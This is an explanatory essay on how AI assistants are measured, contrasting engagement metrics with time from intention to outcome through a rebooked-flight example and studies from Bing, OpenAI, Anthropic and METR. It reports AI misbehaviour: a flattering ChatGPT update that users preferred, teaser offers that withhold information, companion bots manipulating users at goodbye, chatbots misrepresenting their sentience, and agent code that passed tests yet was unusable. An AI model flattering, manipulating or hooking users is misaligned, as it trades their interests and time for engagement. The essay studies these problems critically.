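# Measuring whether an AI assistant saves its users time or holds their attention

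## Engagement, attention and time as measures of an assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini or Grok, is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and tries to carry them out. In the simplest case, someone types a question and reads the reply. Most assistants can now also search the web, run code, send an email or pay for a ticket through connections to other software, which engineers call tools. Some are also proactive, meaning they offer help or information without being asked, such as a reminder, a suggested next step or a warning that a price has changed.

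Companies need to measure how well their AI assistants work for several reasons. To choose between two versions, a company will often give each one to a random share of its users and compare the results. Developers also need a score for training, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Investors, customers and journalists want to know how the product is doing. A company can use one number for all of these purposes, but an error in it does much more damage in training than in a press release.

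Engagement metrics are measures of use, such as time spent, messages sent or days returned, that a company takes as a sign of success. Websites and phone apps relied on them long before chatbots existed, mostly because they are easy to collect. The company's servers already log every message. Whether the user benefited is much harder to find out, because the result often appears outside the software, such as in a meeting the next morning. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. It has some value because people tend to drop products that are no use to them. But people also send more messages when the first answer was wrong, and Microsoft once saw searches per user rise on Bing because a bug had made the results worse.

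A measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, an assistant can draw more messages by being so helpful that people bring it more of their work, or by ending every answer with a question. As long as nobody is trying to raise the message count, it mostly reflects helpfulness. Once a company trains or selects models for a higher count, it will get whichever behaviour raises the count most easily, even if the company didn't intend that.

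### A cancelled flight

Other measures are based on the user's task. Intention-to-outcome time is the time from when a person wants something done until it is done correctly, including checking and repair. Clarification burden is the time and effort the user spends on the assistant's questions. An interruption count is the number of messages that needlessly drew the user away from something else.

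Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight. She reads the notice at work at 2:00 and spends two minutes asking her assistant to rebook her. At 2:03 it asks whether she has to arrive tonight and whether she would accept a connection. These are clarifying questions, requests for information the assistant needs to do the task as she wants. She has already gone back to work and doesn't see them until 2:15. She checks her calendar and answers by 2:18. At 2:25 the assistant reports a direct flight that costs $90 more and asks whether to buy it. She takes a minute to decide and says yes. This pause for approval is a check-in. The booking arrives at 2:30. She reads it, notices that her checked bag wasn't carried over to the new ticket, and writes back by 2:34. The assistant adds the bag at 2:40, and she has confirmed this by 2:41. At 2:50 it sends her an offer for a hotel she doesn't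 need.

| Measure | Value for this errand |
|---|---|
| Messages the traveller sends (an engagement metric) | 4 |
| Intention-to-outcome time, elapsed | 41 minutes |
| Intention-to-outcome time, active | 11 minutes |
| Clarification burden | 2 questions, 3 minutes of her time, 15 minutes with the task at a standstill |
| Interruptions | 5 messages, of which 1 was a false alarm; also 1 miss |

Elapsed time is all the time a task takes, and active time is the part that occupies the user. An assistant can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose a traveler uses an assistant to get a new plane ticket, which takes 41 minutes, 11 of them active. Without the assistant, she would have spent 25 minutes on the airline's website, doing nothing else. Compared with that baseline, she saves 14 minutes of active time but gets her ticket 16 minutes later. The delay matters more if the last seats are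 selling fast. If she has a busy afternoon and plenty of seats are left, she would probably accept it.

The hotel offer is a false alarm, an interruption that was not needed. It came after the errand was over, so it adds nothing to the intention-to-outcome time, which is one reason to count interruptions separately. The missing bag led to a miss, a needed interruption that the assistant did not make, so the traveller had to find out for herself. The bag also shows that the measured time depends on how "correctly" is interpreted. A company working from its booking logs would stop the clock at 2:30, although for the traveller the errand ran until 2:41.

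If the assistant had remembered the bag, she would have sent three messages instead of four. The mistake therefore makes the assistant look better on message count and worse on intention-to-outcome time, which is the basic case for the alternatives. But the alternatives also have a weakness. An assistant that bought the more expensive ticket without asking about the $90 would have cut her active time by a minute, the elapsed time by a little, and the interruptions by one. This would not necessarily have served her better, because she might have said no.

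### What the makers say they aim for

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions the same day. OpenAI also admitted that its measurement had fallen short when an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable. The company had withdrawn the update, changed how it used feedback, and begun measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

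The same post says OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the ground that people come back to what is useful. This fits less well with the rest of the post, since return visits are an engagement metric. The reasoning has some merit, because someone who wasted an hour with an assistant yesterday has a reason to stay away today, while a simple count of minutes has no such correction. But people also come back out of habit, because their employer expects it, or because yesterday's job went wrong. The traveller would have counted as a returning user if she had noticed the missing bag a day later and come back to complain.

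How a company makes money also affects its incentive to hold users' attention. A company that relies on flat subscriptions wants customers to renew, but has little reason to care how long each session lasts, and long sessions use more computing power. Advertising can make longer use more profitable, since more answers presumably mean more places to put an ad. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users in the United States. The principles it published in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," but OpenAI gave no figures to support this.

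Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did the opposite a few weeks later and ruled out ads. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would give the company an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. OpenAI treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, while Anthropic says that return visits, like time spent, don't necessarily go with being helpful. The essay is also marketing for a paid, ad-free product, and the company left open the possibility of changing its policy. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it, and it also applies, though less strongly, to subscriptions, which depend on people coming back too.

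Microsoft's position is less clear. Suleyman (2025), writing as head of the company's AI division, announced a new version of Copilot in *Human-centered AI* and said that "we're not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". The release added long-term memory, an animated character with a face and moods, and a preview of unprompted suggestions based on a user's recent activity. These features don't contradict that aim, but the one new measurement he described was of the assistant's "social intelligence", including how well it "grows conversations", which sounds closer to engagement than to time saved.

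xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, seems to have aimed for engagement itself. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, to track how long people spent talking with the chatbot. This claim comes from two unnamed people, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's detailed questions. The reporters also obtained the written instructions for Grok's companion characters, which included "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question". That instruction is consistent with the metric, but the report does not establish that one led to the other. User active seconds is nearly the same measure as active time in the flight example, except that xAI apparently wanted to increase it, while the traveller wants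 to reduce it.

### What they have published as measurements

Most published figures are of the older kind, which measure usage. OpenAI's public collection of usage data, Signals, ranks countries by messages sent per person and sorts messages by type of use, with figures up to September 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) summarizes these data as showing that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, as time goes on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), released that October, links use to 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries. These figures show what people do with ChatGPT, but not how often they finish what they came to do.

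In an August 2026 study, OpenAI compared its business customers' use of ChatGPT, measured in messages and tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), with their revenue per employee. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the study found no meaningful association after controlling for other factors. This is weaker evidence against engagement metrics than it may seem, because the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT and so could not reflect any benefit from it.

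OpenAI has come closer to measuring time saved with a survey. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025), the company surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and put the average saving at about 40 to 60 minutes a day. This figure relies on people's own estimates of how long the work would have taken them without AI. OpenAI's later *How agents are transforming work* reported that in May 2026 more than 70% of the users of Codex, its coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. The hour describes the size of the task, which is easy to confuse with the time saved. The 70% would include a user who spent fifty minutes checking and fixing the result.

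Anthropic has published figures closer to the alternatives, though only for its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures measure the agent's working time, but they don't show whether the user spent that time on something else or watching the screen.

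The same study counted how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clear up a vague request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic cautioned that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Measuring the clarification burden would also require knowing how long people needed to answer and whether their answers changed the work.

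For outcomes, the closest thing to OpenAI's stated test is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had succeeded in what they set out to do. A stricter grade, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests or an explicit confirmation from the user. The choice of grade matters enormously. Where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 77% of sessions were at least a partial success and only 15% a verified one. For users at an intermediate level or above, the figures were 91 to 92% and 28 to 33%. Some of the gap must be successful work that left no trace in the transcript, and some must be work that merely looked finished, but nobody can tell how much of each from the transcripts alone. Anthropic acknowledged that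 it does not observe real-world outcomes, such as whether people went on to use the code or threw it away. (The study also opens with an engagement metric: Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That could be 20 hours well spent or 20 hours of supervision.)

The published measurements lag behind the stated aims. None of these figures is an intention-to-outcome time, measured from the user's wish to a result that holds up and compared with a baseline. Part of the reason is surely that engagement is easier to count than the alternatives. Before anyone pays for better instruments, though, two questions need answers. The first is whether a shorter errand, fewer questions and fewer interruptions leave people better off, and for which kinds of task. The second is whether the measures would still be reliable if assistants were trained to improve them. An assistant trained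 to shorten the traveller's errand might learn to stop asking about the $90 rather than to search for flights faster.

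## How engagement metrics can reward a worse assistant

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that compared two versions on random groups of users. A bug gave one group very poor search results. People in that group made over 10% more distinct queries than people in the other group, and Bing earned over 30% more revenue from each of them. Bing's executives had made revenue per search and the company's share of all web queries two of their main long-term goals, so judged by those goals alone, Microsoft should have kept the bug.

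People who don't find what they want rephrase the query and try again. They also click on more ads, because ads look more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more at first, and then loses its customers to competitors.

To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

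A search session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each start 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries in each, for a total of 20,000 queries a month. If the results get worse and people need 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If people later take a fifth of their sessions to another search engine, it falls to 17,600. But that might take months, and a two-week experiment would end long before then.

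The number of users can't serve as a criterion in an experiment, because the company decides how many people see each version. A better search engine should lower queries per session, because people want to find their answers quickly, but queries also fall when people give up. It should raise sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people come back with more to look up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Their account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user, so the case for this metric rests on the assumption that satisfied people return.

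### From queries to messages

Similarly, the number of messages people send an assistant equals the number of users, times the tasks per user, times the messages per task.

For errands, messages per task should fall. But worse service can also reduce the number. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined the effect of slow answers on compar:IA, a website where visitors compare chatbots. To separate slowness from the difficulty of the question, the study used how slow the same models were for other visitors on the same day. When the first answer took about 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about two percentage points. A company that wanted fewer messages per conversation would have counted this as progress. The share who returned within a week fell by an estimated 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change. (People go to compar:IA to try out models,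 so their return visits may say little about everyday use.)

Tasks given to an assistant are also hard to count, because people change the subject mid-conversation. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) looked at 67 cases in which people asked a chatbot for shopping advice. The person sent more than one message in 23 of them, but a later message concerned the same purchase in only 18. Counting every multi-message conversation as follow-up would have overstated follow-up by 28%.

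If a company falls back on sessions, as Bing did, a failure can improve both metrics by raising sessions per user and lowering messages per session. Suppose the traveller with the cancelled flight doesn't notice the missing bag until the next morning. Her four messages then make up two sessions, with an average of two messages each. With an assistant that remembered the bag, she would have had one session of three messages.

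### Why people come back

Tasks per user may rise because people hand more work to an assistant that does it well, but also because they come back out of habit or dependence. Social media companies also seek return visits. According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company aims to increase the number of sessions by teenagers, not their total time in the app, though he admitted that their time had also been rising. Bing chose much the same measure, but satisfaction is a less obvious explanation for another visit to Instagram.

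OpenAI's overly agreeable update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of this problem in an assistant. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by that spring the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates on some of its users. A version that staff called HH did best, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday, and by Sunday, after users complained, had decided to withdraw it.

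OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, so the return rate probably didn't cause it. But the return rate should have worked as a check, and instead it counted in favour of the release. Chief executive Sam Altman said the version OpenAI went back to was also too flattering.

Heavy use can also accompany harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Either way, frequent visits from these users would be poor evidence that the product was helping them.

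### Closing offers

An assistant can also get more messages out of a task by ending its answer with an offer, such as "Want me to turn this into a checklist?" Some of these offers save time. A person who asked what a letter from the tax office means may well want a draft reply, and "yes" is quicker to type than a new request. Other offers are teasers that hold back information the assistant could have included in the answer. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduced an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" stylists make, without naming it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, classes deliberately withholding information in this way as an engagement hook, along with making users feel guilty about their absence and inviting them to return for reasons unrelated to a concrete task.

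Some developers of earlier chatbots openly aimed for longer conversations. Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014, to maximise the number of conversation turns per session. This goal makes some sense for a companion, since people use it for the conversation itself, but much less for an assistant they ask to rebook a flight.

The measured rate of closing offers in current models depends heavily on the model and the counting method. A March 2026 blog post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, used a language model to sort 864 answers from eight models. Gemini 3 Flash offered extra work in 6% of its answers, three Claude models in 16 to 18%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 71%. None of the answers contained a teaser, after the author corrected three misjudged cases by hand. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found soft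 follow-up offers in only about 4% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 shopping prompts. That count used a list of phrases, which misses offers worded differently, and it covered a different model and a narrower set of questions. Neither measurement shows how many users accept the offers, or whether those who do are better off.

The clearest evidence about effects comes from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested five manipulative replies to a user's goodbye, including a hint that the user was about to miss something. Each reply increased engagement on all three of the study's measures compared with an ordinary reply. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment. Three quarters of the participants explicitly repeated that they wanted to leave, and each repetition added another message. People probably react differently to a work assistant than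 to a companion, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the experiment shows that the number of messages can rise even when enjoyment plays no part.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had fallen into delusional exchanges with chatbots. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest ran over 50% longer. These are correlations, and a person who was already deeply absorbed might both invite such messages and keep talking. Still, if a company trained a model for longer conversations, I would expect the model to learn these behaviours, among others.

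Press reports often treat closing offers as proof of a motive. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* called them an engagement strategy, without citing evidence from inside any company. The blog post on engagement bait gives some reason to doubt this. ChatGPT's teasers seem to have appeared in several models at once, and the author still got them on March 16 but could no longer produce one on March 17. The author also asked the same family of models a question known to draw teasers, this time without the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message), and got none in 450 attempts. These results suggest that OpenAI had changed an instruction rather than trained the models to prolong chats. They don't show why anyone wrote the instruction, and the author calls the evidence on timing speculative.

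### Using a product more than one would choose

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still make its assistant worse by relying on engagement metrics. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

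Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, such as a post or a video, and continues to the next one if the item appeals to it. The reflective self, whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones, decides whether to visit at all. It can also end the visit, but only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Four quantities determine what happens. An item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self is still interested, and the user could spend the same time elsewhere for a value of *W*. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self insists on another item with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. A session then has a useful part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an overstay, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items and brings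 the user nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Increasing moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. With *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.2, the formulas give the first four rows below. The last row shows the effect of better content instead.

| Version of the product | Items per session | Net value to the user |
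|---|---|---|
| No pull (*p* = 0) | 10 | 2 |
| Some pull (*p* = 1/2) | 11 | 1 |
| Strong pull (*p* = 2/3) | 12 | 0 |
| Any stronger pull | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |
| No pull, better content (*q* = 0.917, *v* = 1.217) | 12 | 2.6 |

A company that sees only session length can't tell which of the two versions with 12 items is better, though one is worth 2.6 to the user and the other nothing. If the company keeps increasing the pull, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

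The model fits feeds and open-ended chats better than errands, because someone booking a plane ticket doesn't want ten messages about it, however good each one is. It also partly supports Bing's choice of sessions per user as a metric. In the model, the reflective self expects to stay too long and visits only if the session as a whole is worth it, so a return visit is some evidence of value. But that value may be very small. When the pull is as strong as users will tolerate, they keep coming back and gain nothing. The model also leaves out how past use can change what a person wants later, which is a large part of dependence.

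More pull isn't always bad. If raising *p* from 0 to 1/2 also raised the average value of an item from 1.2 to 1.4, sessions would grow from 10 items to 11, and their value to the user would rise from 2 to 3. This may well happen with an assistant that is pleasant to use, in which case engagement is a fair guide to its value, up to a point.

Engagement can also reveal value that surveys miss. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may have forgotten most of last week's small requests. Someone might call a chatbot a waste of time but still use it to write every letter to their landlord. Asking people what they like doesn't solve the problem with return visits, because users both preferred HH's answers and came back to them. Kleinberg and colleagues propose combining behaviour with even a small amount of other information about what users value, which seems more promising than using either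 alone.

### Ads, subscriptions and growth targets

How a company charges for ads affects what it gains from a longer chat. When OpenAI introduced ads below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, it charged $60 per thousand views. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that the price had dropped as low as $25 within ten weeks, and that OpenAI had begun taking bids of $3 to $5 per click. Charging by the view rewards longer chats. When a company charges by the click, it gains from answers that leave the user with a reason to click, and Bing's users sometimes clicked because the search results were bad.

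OpenAI says in its advertising principles that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and none of this reporting shows that the company weakens answers to sell clicks. But nobody at Bing made the results worse on purpose, and a company that chose between two versions of an assistant by revenue per user could also pick the worse one unintentionally. Kohavi and colleagues advise trying to raise revenue per user only if measures such as sessions per user don't suffer.

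Follow-up questions can also carry advertising. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tested sponsored ones in 2024 and 2025. The Next Web reports that the company then gave up advertising altogether, citing users' trust.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business, but they are growing fast. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that ad revenue reached a yearly pace of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday period and $1 billion in August. Holiday shopping inflates such a figure, and OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. In October, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the ads had also spread to new parts of the product, including image generation.

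Subscriptions also put pressure on companies to keep people coming back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that subscriber losses remained a problem. ChatGPT has since passed one billion.

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI had played down time spent as a goal, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that he told staff the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement because it concerns daily users rather than time spent. But OpenAI could meet it with either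 a more useful assistant or a more flattering one, and results from HH had shown a few months earlier that flattery could work.

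## Measuring the time from intention to outcome

Researchers have timed people at computers for decades, but intention-to-outcome time has no standard definition. Two companies could measure the same errand honestly and publish quite different figures, because they started or stopped the clock at different moments. For the traveller with the cancelled flight, there are at least four possible figures:

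| Clock starts when | Minutes until the assistant reports a booking | Minutes until she confirms it is right |
|---|---|---|
| she wants a new flight (2:00) | 30 | 41 |
| she sends her first message (2:02) | 28 | 39 |

The longest of these times is nearly half as long again as the shortest.

### When the clock starts and stops

A company that relies on its logs has to start timing at the user's first message. This favours an assistant that needs long, carefully worded requests, because the time spent writing the first one isn't counted. Timing from when the user first wanted the outcome would include it, but that moment is hard to date. Someone may also want to sort out their pension for three years before doing anything about it, and those years would hide any difference between assistants. A workable compromise is to start when the person turns to the task, for example by opening the app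 or beginning to write the request. This leaves out the improvement when an assistant makes a dreaded job so easy to begin that people stop putting it off.

The choice of end point usually matters more. The easiest one to log is the moment when the assistant reports success or its work passes an automatic test, but the work may not be usable yet. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave 18 real programming tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then inspected 15 submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and found none that the project could have used without changes. It estimated that the 4 that had passed needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had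 spent on such a task.

Those are rough estimates for very few pieces of code, and models have improved a great deal since. But METR later had maintainers of such projects review AI-written code that had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted much of this code into their projects. The grader seldom rejected valid code. In a check of 27 problems, it had done so on only one.

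Stopping the clock when the user accepts the result is better, but users accept things they haven't checked. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask a model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6. The second analyst's measured time is 28 minutes shorter, but Lijo regards the checking and correcting as postponed, since whoever finds the errors will have to do it later.

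The strictest end point is when the result proves correct, but that may take months, or never happen if nobody checks. Lijo's solution is to time the work until the user hands it over, then have an independent auditor check the result without knowing whether AI was involved. Comparing work done with and without the assistant then gives two numbers: the time saved and the change in the share of results that contain a defect. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the break-even time per defect. If an assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. The careless analyst saved 28 minutes but let through two wrong figures, so the break-even time is 14 minutes per figure, and most wrong figures in a client's brief take longer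 than that to deal with.

An audit works well for a figure from a company filing, which is either right or wrong, but less well for advice on whether to take a job. The person who loses time to an error may also be someone other than the user. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study, engineers reported how many hours their own tools had saved or lost them, so the figure excluded the hours they spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

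With these choices, intention-to-outcome time runs from when a person turns to a task until they have a result that would pass an independent check. It also includes any time anyone later spends correcting the result.

### Where the minutes go

The total has five parts:

elapsed time = stating the request + waiting + answering questions + reading and checking + repair

Active time is everything except the waiting, provided that the user can do something else in the meantime.

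Suppose an airline cancels another of the traveller's flights a month later, and this time she answers the assistant's question as soon as it arrives. She spends 2 minutes stating the request, 1 answering the question, 3 reading and checking the booking, and 4 getting a mistake in it corrected. The assistant works for 10 minutes in all.

| Minutes | First errand | Second errand |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the request | 2 | 2 |
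| Waiting | 30 | 10 |
| Answering questions and approving the price | 4 | 1 |
| Reading, checking and repair | 5 | 7 |
| **Elapsed time** | 41 | 20 |
| **Active time** | 11 | 10 |
| **Active time saved, against 25 by hand** | 14 | 15 |

Elapsed time fell by half, while active time hardly changed. In the first errand, 12 of the 30 minutes of waiting passed because she hadn't seen the assistant's questions, and a faster model wouldn't have shortened that delay. In the second, even an instant model could remove only 10 of the 20 minutes. A company that recorded only the totals couldn't tell which part to work on.

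Lijo uses a similar formula to explain why careless work looks fast. It has no term for the assistant's questions, but it splits repair into its causes:

expected time = *P* + *L* + *V* + *q* · *s*(*V*) · *R*

Here *P* is the time spent specifying the task, *L* the waiting time and *V* the time spent checking. The draft is wrong with probability *q*, and the user finds the error with probability *s*(*V*), which increases with *V*. A repair takes *R* minutes. Checking less shortens the measured time both by lowering *V* and by lowering the repair term, because users don't repair errors they haven't found.

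The few studies that have timed the parts separately suggest that the model's speed matters little for small tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 people do short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article, either alone or with GPT-4o. The model took 2.89 seconds to respond on average, and the rest was human time. Overall, the time people spent writing the request did not differ significantly from the time they spent dealing with the answer. But on a logic problem, where the model tended to give long answers that were hard to follow, people spent nearly two minutes longer on the answer than on the request.

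Writing the request can take up much of the time spent on a small task. In a companion study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who pasted in the task's instructions needed 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 for those who wrote their own request. Those who pasted did not report noticeably less effort. Yu and colleagues, however, found slightly less effort among those who pasted but no clear saving in time. People chose whether to paste, so other differences between them may explain both results.

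Programmers often spend much of their time with an assistant reading and checking its output. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) timed 16 programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. They spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses and 7.5 minutes writing prompts. In the case study of engineers, 67 people described how they had lost time with coding agents. Almost half mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying.

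*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models tasks that an agent carries out in many steps. For repair, it counts the time a user needs to confirm whether the work so far is correct, diagnose where it went wrong, explain the correction and redo what followed. A wrong assumption at the third of thirty steps is harder to diagnose than the traveller's missing bag, and discovering it late means redoing more steps.

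### An experiment with two search engines

Measuring task time would matter little if people didn't care how long their tasks took. The most useful early evidence that they do comes from web search. *Evaluating Web Search Using Task Completion Time* (Xu and Mease, 2009) compared two search algorithms, A and B. A had scored moderately better on a conventional measure of how relevant the results were, and the study tested whether people also finished tasks faster with it.

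They first paid 150 people to describe something they had recently struggled to find online, such as which governor of Washington State had served the shortest term in the past hundred years. They drew 100 descriptions at random from the 144 that were usable. They then recruited 200 other people and assigned half to each algorithm, but only 93 in one group and 83 in the other started before the tasks ran out. About 29 people attempted each task with each algorithm. Participants clicked one button to start and another to finish, and were told to continue until they believed they had the answer or thought a typical user would give up. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

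Longer searches were less satisfying. Across 5,756 attempts, the correlation between satisfaction and the logarithm of time was −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. When Xu and Mease averaged the results for each task, it was about −0.85. But these correlations could arise simply because hard searches are both slow and annoying. A company choosing between two versions needs to know whether the same task becomes more satisfying when it takes less time. So Xu and Mease also calculated how much the two algorithms differed in time and in satisfaction on each task, and found a correlation of −0.44 between those differences. This supports time as a measure, but the differences in time account for only about a fifth of the variation in the satisfaction differences.

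Xu and Mease estimated that the same person would take 17% longer on the same task with algorithm B than with algorithm A, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 33%. The interval is wide mainly because some people are consistently slower than others. Completion times differed slightly more between two random people doing the same task than between two random tasks done by the same person. Because each participant used only one algorithm, a few more fast people in one group could have produced much of the difference.

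They therefore recommended a cross-over design, in which everyone does half of their tasks with A and the other half with B, and nobody does the same task twice. With *m* people in each of two groups and 2*n* tasks per person, the variance of the estimated difference is:

separate groups: 2*σ*<sub>U</sub>²/*m* + *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²/(*mn*)

cross-over: *σ*<sub>ε</sub>²/(*mn*)

Here *σ*<sub>U</sub>² is the variation between people, and *σ*<sub>ε</sub>² is the variation that remains after accounting for people and tasks. In the cross-over design, each person's general slowness affects both algorithms equally and cancels out. With the values from the experiment (*m* = 90, *n* = 15, *σ*<sub>U</sub>² = 0.23, *σ*<sub>ε</sub>² = 0.53), the variance drops from 0.0055 with separate groups to 0.0004 with the cross-over design. Separate groups would need more than ten times as many people to be as precise.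 Xu and Mease calculated this and did not run the second experiment, but the same reasoning applies directly to assistants.

The experiment counted giving up as finishing, and its time data did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Any measure of this kind can have the same weakness. An algorithm that quickly discouraged people would have done well on time, and only the satisfaction ratings would have shown the problem.

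### Searches that end without a click

Real users don't click a button when they have finished. For years, search companies treated a click on a result as a sign of success and a query with no click or follow-up as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that many of these abandoned queries were successes, which they called good abandonment. For example, someone who searches for the value of a dollar in pounds can read it on the results page and leave.

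The three researchers, all at Google, sampled 3,600 queries from the United States, Japan and China that users hadn't followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. They judged that the share of these queries an ideal results page could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These are upper bounds, because the researchers had only the wording of the query to go on. Of the queries an ideal page could have answered, Google's actual page clearly or possibly answered 56% on computers and 70% on phones. For example, the page for "1 USD in GBP" gave the exchange rate and the page for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" didn't give the fare, but the two searches look the same in the logs.

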